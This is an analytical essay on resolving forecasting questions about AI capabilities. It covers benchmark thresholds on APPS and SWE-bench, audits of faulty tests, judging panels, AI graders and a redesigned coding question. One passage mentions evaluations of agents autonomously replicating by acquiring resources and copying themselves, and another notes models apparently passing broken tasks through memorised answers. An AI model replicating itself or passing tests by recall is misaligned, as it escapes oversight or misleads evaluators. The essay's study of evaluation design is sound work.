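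The scores and comments are more informative than the count. Neither paper came close to acceptance, and the program that reviewed drafts for the agents never recommended accepting one. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases could have lowered the scores somewhat, but they are unlikely to have reduced a good paper's score to 1.

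Two-thirds of the collaborators suspected that better scaffolding might have helped. To check, the team repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, now the name of OpenAI's coding agent. The model spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for larger experiments or writing. Most of the earlier failures recurred. After this, a resolution council would probably not be 95% sure that a competent team could get publishable research out of these models. It might not be 95% sure that a team couldn't, either, because nobody had spent months trying.

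Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If a question required demonstrated capability, the model would not count until someone used it without those limits and published the result. The Metaculus wording includes "if it chose to!", so a resolver might have to count the model as capable of research that Anthropic doesn't let its customers do with it.

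## Benchmarks, judging panels and AI graders as substitutes for contested words

A resolver has no procedure for deciding what Fable 5 could do without its limits. Some question writers avoided that difficulty by basing the outcome on a test score, a panel's vote or an AI system's verdict. People still have to use judgement to write the test, choose the panel or check the AI system, but they can do much of this before anyone knows which side their choices will favor.

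### A score in place of "competent"

Metaculus question 7398 is about when an AI will solve over 80% of competition-level coding problems on its first try. One of its URLs contains the words "when will computers be competent programmers", so the 80% threshold is probably its definition of "competent".

Archived copies of the question have no fine print, but it most likely refers to APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems with a "competition" level. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced the collection a month before the question opened. The competition level contains the 1,361 hardest problems, which are comparable to those in the International Olympiad in Informatics and similar contests, and 1,000 of them are in the test set. All four models tested in the paper scored 0% at this level under the strict measure, which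 gives credit for a problem only if the model's program passes every test case.

This standard is much easier to apply than "competent". Anyone who runs the same model in the same way should get about the same score, and 1,000 problems are enough to measure a success rate of 80% to within about 2.5 percentage points. However, the human solutions in APPS average only 18 lines, so a model could exceed 80% without having changed a large program or asked customers what they wanted.

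Somebody also has to run the test and publish the score. Question 7398 was still open in October 2025, with a median of May 26, 2027, according to its latest archived trace, in the list of related questions beside RyanBeck's *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (2024). Researchers still use APPS, and *MAS-OPD* (2026), a September paper on training teams of models, includes it among six benchmarks. But the published scores are weak evidence of how well the best AI systems would do. In March, *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reported 38.0% on the competition problems, and the results aggregator Wizwand still listed 38 in June. That score came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which the researchers used to compare their framework fairly with earlier ones.

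Developers of new models typically publish contest ratings or overall pass rates instead, as *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) points out. A system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra worked on the 2026 IOI problems live, under the contest's limits on time, internet access and submissions. Its developers report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) that it scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. This result doesn't meet the 80% condition, because IOI contestants can submit more than once and earn points for partial solutions. Still, it suggests that 38% is a very poor guide to what AI systems could do on such problems in 2026.

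In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Barnett and Besiroglu used the same 80% threshold on APPS as one of seven milestones, and offered to bet that no more than one would be met by 2026. They required a public document with the score and excluded any model that had trained on test problems. APPS took its problems from public websites and came with 232,421 human solutions, so most current models have probably seen some of them. A strict resolver might therefore have to reject a model that scored 95%.

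Both men conceded in 2023, more than two years before the deadline. People who bet with each other can stop once they agree on the likely result, but Metaculus has to wait for a score that matches the question's wording. Question 7398 can stay open until 2081.

A question about the best score on a fixed date can resolve even if no system reaches a particular threshold. A group of Metaculus questions covered the best first-try score on the easiest APPS problems in each year from 2022 to 2025. One resolved to 54.5%, above the median forecast of 42.5%, and another to 7.08%, below the 11.9% that Metaculus users expected. But if researchers stop running the test, such a question resolves to an outdated record.

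A live contest has a fixed date, and its new problems make memorized answers less of a concern. A Manifold market on an AI winning IOI gold requires the AI to do so in the most recent contest, under human time limits and without internet access. Good Judgment Open users forecast the winning score in the 2025 ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems. The answer that November was between 20% and 30%. RyanBeck's question about Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests, resolved NO, but that doesn't by itself show that the best systems tried and lost.

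In 2024, Metaculus and Harvard's AI Safety Student Team ran a series of questions that dealt more directly with agents. It covered GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks, and the ability of agents to replicate autonomously, which roughly means acquiring resources and copying themselves to other computers. Developers usually test replication in parts, such as setting up a server, so a high average score could overstate an agent's ability to do the whole task.

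### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, an AI system reads a description of a problem and changes the code to fix it. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests. One of the later Metaculus questions, from 2024, is about when models will reach 90% on this benchmark.

In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified, advised developers to stop using it. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another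 name fails. In another 26, the tests covered features outside the description.

A system that solved every other task and failed these 82 would score 83.6%. To reach 90%, it would have to pass at least 32 of the faulty ones. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, and correctly stated that a later version of the software had introduced it. Every leading model in the audit could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or their solutions, so gains above about 84% may partly reflect better memorization of the answers.

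A resolver could leave out the faulty tasks, but that would change the question after people had forecast on it. The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 404 tasks passed. Removing the 82 faulty tasks would raise that score to about 97% if none of the passes were on faulty tasks, but only to 89% if 31 were. Whether a model had reached 90% would therefore depend on a correction nobody had agreed on beforehand.

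OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, human reviewers judged 249 tasks broken, while AI agents under human supervision found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

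A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks. Only 482 tasks were sound by the human count, so a system with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones, or at least 56 by the agents' count. This is possible because some tests accept incomplete fixes, and because a model can sometimes guess or remember what an overly strict test requires.

Faulty tests can therefore move a score in either direction. Suppose one system writes correct solutions to 90% of tasks, but the tests reject 16% of those solutions. It scores 0.90 × 0.84, or about 76%. Another system solves 76% of tasks on a different benchmark, where the tests accept 20% of wrong solutions. It scores 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.20, or about 81%. If the threshold is 80% on both benchmarks, only the weaker system passes.

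Some APPS problems have lenient tests. Hendrycks and colleagues checked 12 problems that one model had apparently solved, each with only two test cases, and found that eight of the solutions were wrong. They reported a false positive rate below 1% by dividing those eight by the 886 two-test problems that the model hadn't really solved. That is a fair estimate of the effect on the score, but two-thirds of the apparent successes were false. If the answer to a problem is YES or NO, random guessing passes two tests a quarter of the time and 21 tests about once in two million. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, found that every model's score fell as the number of test cases increased.

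OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it couldn't reveal much about lenient tests. OpenAI also sells models that compete on these benchmarks, though in the second audit it criticized a test that it had recommended and on which scores were rising quickly. Both audits are good reasons not to set a threshold near 100%, and a question writer should decide in advance what happens if somebody finds errors in the test.

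### Three judges and twenty papers

A panel can assess things that are hard to test automatically. In Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, three judges will review the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026. The market resolves YES if they decide that AI agents produced at least ten of the papers mostly on their own. For each paper, a person may set a high-level goal and redirect the agent a little, but all of that person's input must fit in fewer than ten short instructions.

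The market's creator has a $1,000 bet on NO against Geby Jaff, the founder of Archivara, and also trades in the market, but promises to follow the judges' votes. This protects other traders better than letting a creator who has bet decide alone. The criteria describe the judges as "pre-agreed", but the March 2026 copy named only one and listed the other two as "TBD". Traders gave YES an 11% chance without knowing who most of the judges would be.

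"Fewer than ten instructions" improves on "mostly autonomous". The two papers that AI agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues might meet that limit, since people intervened only a few times, although reviewers rejected both. But a published paper rarely shows how many instructions its authors gave. The judges would have to ask for records, and authors may want to exaggerate their own part, or the agent's part if they sell agents.

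A majority vote doesn't help much when records are missing, because judges who lack the same information will tend to make the same mistake. It helps more when their errors are independent. In that case, if each of three judges is right about a paper 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896).

It is also unclear who decides which papers are the "top 20", and by what measure. Papers from December 2026 will have few citations by June 2027. Even a random sample of 20 would be small. If agents had done 40% of all AI research papers in this way, the sample would still contain at least ten of them about 24% of the time. The best papers aren't a random sample, and they may need more human judgement than average ones. Most of the research in December's papers will also have taken place months before the date in the title.

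Researchers who compiled a long list of AI questions in 2023, with recommendations for Open Philanthropy, used panels much more broadly. They worded many hard questions so that a resolution council would give its best estimate, for example of the year when 30% of labs at American universities would first be using AI to propose theories and design experiments. They marked other important questions as unresolvable with reasonable effort, such as how long it would take to go from automating 15% of labor to 60%. They considered the boundary between the two groups fairly arbitrary, and a council would help only if its members were willing to do the work.

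The Manifold judges have 20 papers to read, which three people could do in a few weeks. A council estimating how many university labs use AI in this way would need surveys that may not exist. Its members could still agree on a year, but forecasters would mostly be predicting which method the council would use.

The list includes a useful precaution for benchmark questions. One question was about when AI systems would reach 95% on RobustBench, a test of resistance to misleading inputs. It would resolve when somebody built a model that could reach that score, even if nobody submitted the model. If the maintainers stopped updating the benchmark, the council would make its best guess. A similar clause might have prevented the problem with question 7398.

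Another question on the list, which has no such clause, was whether the best score on the competition problems in APPS would stall, improving by less than 1% over four years, before it reached 60%. If researchers lose interest in APPS, the best score stays where it is, and the question could resolve YES even while AI systems get much better at programming.

The list's question on long-term autonomous work replaced duration with an amount of text. An AI had to complete a task after working continuously and producing a week's worth of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The researchers assumed 100 words a minute for eight hours a day, or about 420,000 tokens a week. A model that writes 100 tokens a second reaches that total in 70 minutes. The count is easy to verify, but it measures how much a model writes rather than whether it can manage a long project.

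### AI systems as resolvers

AI graders could make careful resolution much cheaper. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and gave a verdict on each question. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 served as tiebreaker on the 131 questions where they disagreed.

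The system resolved 436 questions YES and 1,058 NO, and annulled five. An expert forecaster then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, averaging 13 minutes per question even with AI assistance, and found two wrong answers and two questions the system should have annulled.

| Measure | Found in the 100 questions | Estimate for all questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong resolutions | 4 | 4.9% | 1.6–9.8% |
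| Questions that deserved annulment | 3 | 3.9% | 1.1–8.4% |

The estimates are slightly higher than the raw counts imply because Bosse and colleagues started by assuming that every rate was equally likely. They compare the 3.9% favorably with about 8% on Metaculus, but their interval includes 8%, and the platforms' questions cover different subjects. Outside forecasters rated 149 of the generated questions and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

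The system's low annulment rate is more worrying for contested questions. If 3.9% of the 1,499 questions deserved annulment, the system should have annulled nearly 60, but it annulled five. All five annulments came from Opus 4.5. The Gemini agents would not have annulled any, and they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. If a question depended on a word like "reliably" or "unaided", such a grader would probably pick an answer where a careful person would say that the text doesn't determine one.

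Voting among AI agents has the same weakness as voting among judges who are all missing the same records. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other 70 times, and each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, about 100 times. Varying the instructions made the votes somewhat more independent, but all three agents still shared the tendencies of one model.

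The generated questions don't closely resemble questions about AI agents. Most came from news articles and the rest from revenue forecasts for large companies. Bosse and colleagues sorted them into 12 topics, including regulation, court cases and hurricanes, but none was AI. Typical questions were about whether a regulator would approve a drug or a published statistic would exceed a certain number. The agents also drafted 14,073 questions and kept only about 11%, after removing duplicates and any draft that didn't get top marks for clarity and ease of resolution. This filtering would probably have removed a vague question about autonomy, so the 4.9% error rate is weak evidence of how well an AI would resolve one.

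The graders had the most trouble with databases they couldn't search properly and with obscure events that might not have happened. Questions about agents often concern such events. If no article describes an AI earning $10,000, perhaps no AI did, or perhaps one did and its owner didn't publicize it.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro gives a better idea of how AI graders handle software. Its AI agents could run tests and inspect the code, and a researcher made the final decision, but the agents still found fewer faults than the human reviewers. The biggest difference was in tests that accept incomplete work. The human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. A grader that misses incomplete work would resolve too many questions about coding agents as YES.

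### Rewriting the 10,000-line question

The Metaculus question on whether an AI will "reliably construct bug-free code" of more than 10,000 lines before 2030 could use several of these devices together. A new headline might be "Will an AI system successfully write at least 17 of 20 programs in a public test in the second half of 2029?" The fine print would contain these rules:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
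| Tasks | 20 unpublished programs, each with a human-written version of at least 10,000 lines. The AI gets only a customer's description in ordinary language. |
| Permitted help | A non-programmer may answer the AI's questions about what the program should do. Nobody may comment on the code, edit it or choose among versions. |
| Resources | Any tools and internal retries, for up to a week and $5,000 per program. |
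| Success on one task | The program passes hidden tests, and two engineers who use it for a day find no error that loses data, gives a wrong result or blocks a described function. |
| Trials and success rate | One submission per task, with at least 17 successes in 20. |
| Systems | Three, which the judges choose before anyone sees the tasks. |
| Judges | Three software engineers whose names are in the question from the start and who have no stake in the result. They decide disputes by majority without knowing which system wrote the code. |
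| If nobody runs the test by the end of 2029 | The question is void. A companion question on whether the test will take place resolves NO. |

Using the length of the human version means an AI gains nothing by padding its code. To avoid the faults in SWE-bench, the organizers should also have a second team write each program from the description alone. The tests are too strict if that team's correct version fails, and too lenient if a deliberately incomplete version passes.

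A system with a true success rate of 90% would pass this test about 87% of the time, and one with a rate of 80% would pass about 41% of the time. A system with a rate of 65% would pass only 4% of the time, but if three such systems took the test, the chance that at least one passed would be about 13%, assuming independent results. The test therefore gives "reliably" a definite but fairly modest meaning. Supporting a claim of a 95% success rate would take at least 59 programs.

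Even 20 programs would be expensive. Sumner assumed that a human port of Bun would proceed at about 89 lines an hour. At that pace, writing one version of each program would take more than 2,200 hours. Companies could donate unpublished internal programs, but somebody would still have to pay for the second versions and the engineers' time, and quite possibly nobody would.

The companion question helps a reader see whether forecasters doubt the technology or the funding. If forecasters give a 40% chance that the test will take place and a 75% chance that a system will pass if it does, the chance of a public success is 0.40 × 0.75, or 30%. The 75% may be too high as an estimate of what AI systems can do, because sponsors are more likely to pay for a test that they expect an AI to pass.

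The rewritten question no longer measures whether code is literally free of bugs, so a YES wouldn't refute Marcus. It also doesn't test whether other programmers can understand the code, whether the AI can maintain it for years, or whether it can handle a customer who changes her mind halfway through. Secret systems are excluded because the judges can't choose them. A YES also wouldn't show when AI became good enough, since the result would be the same whether a system could first have passed in 2027 or in December 2029.
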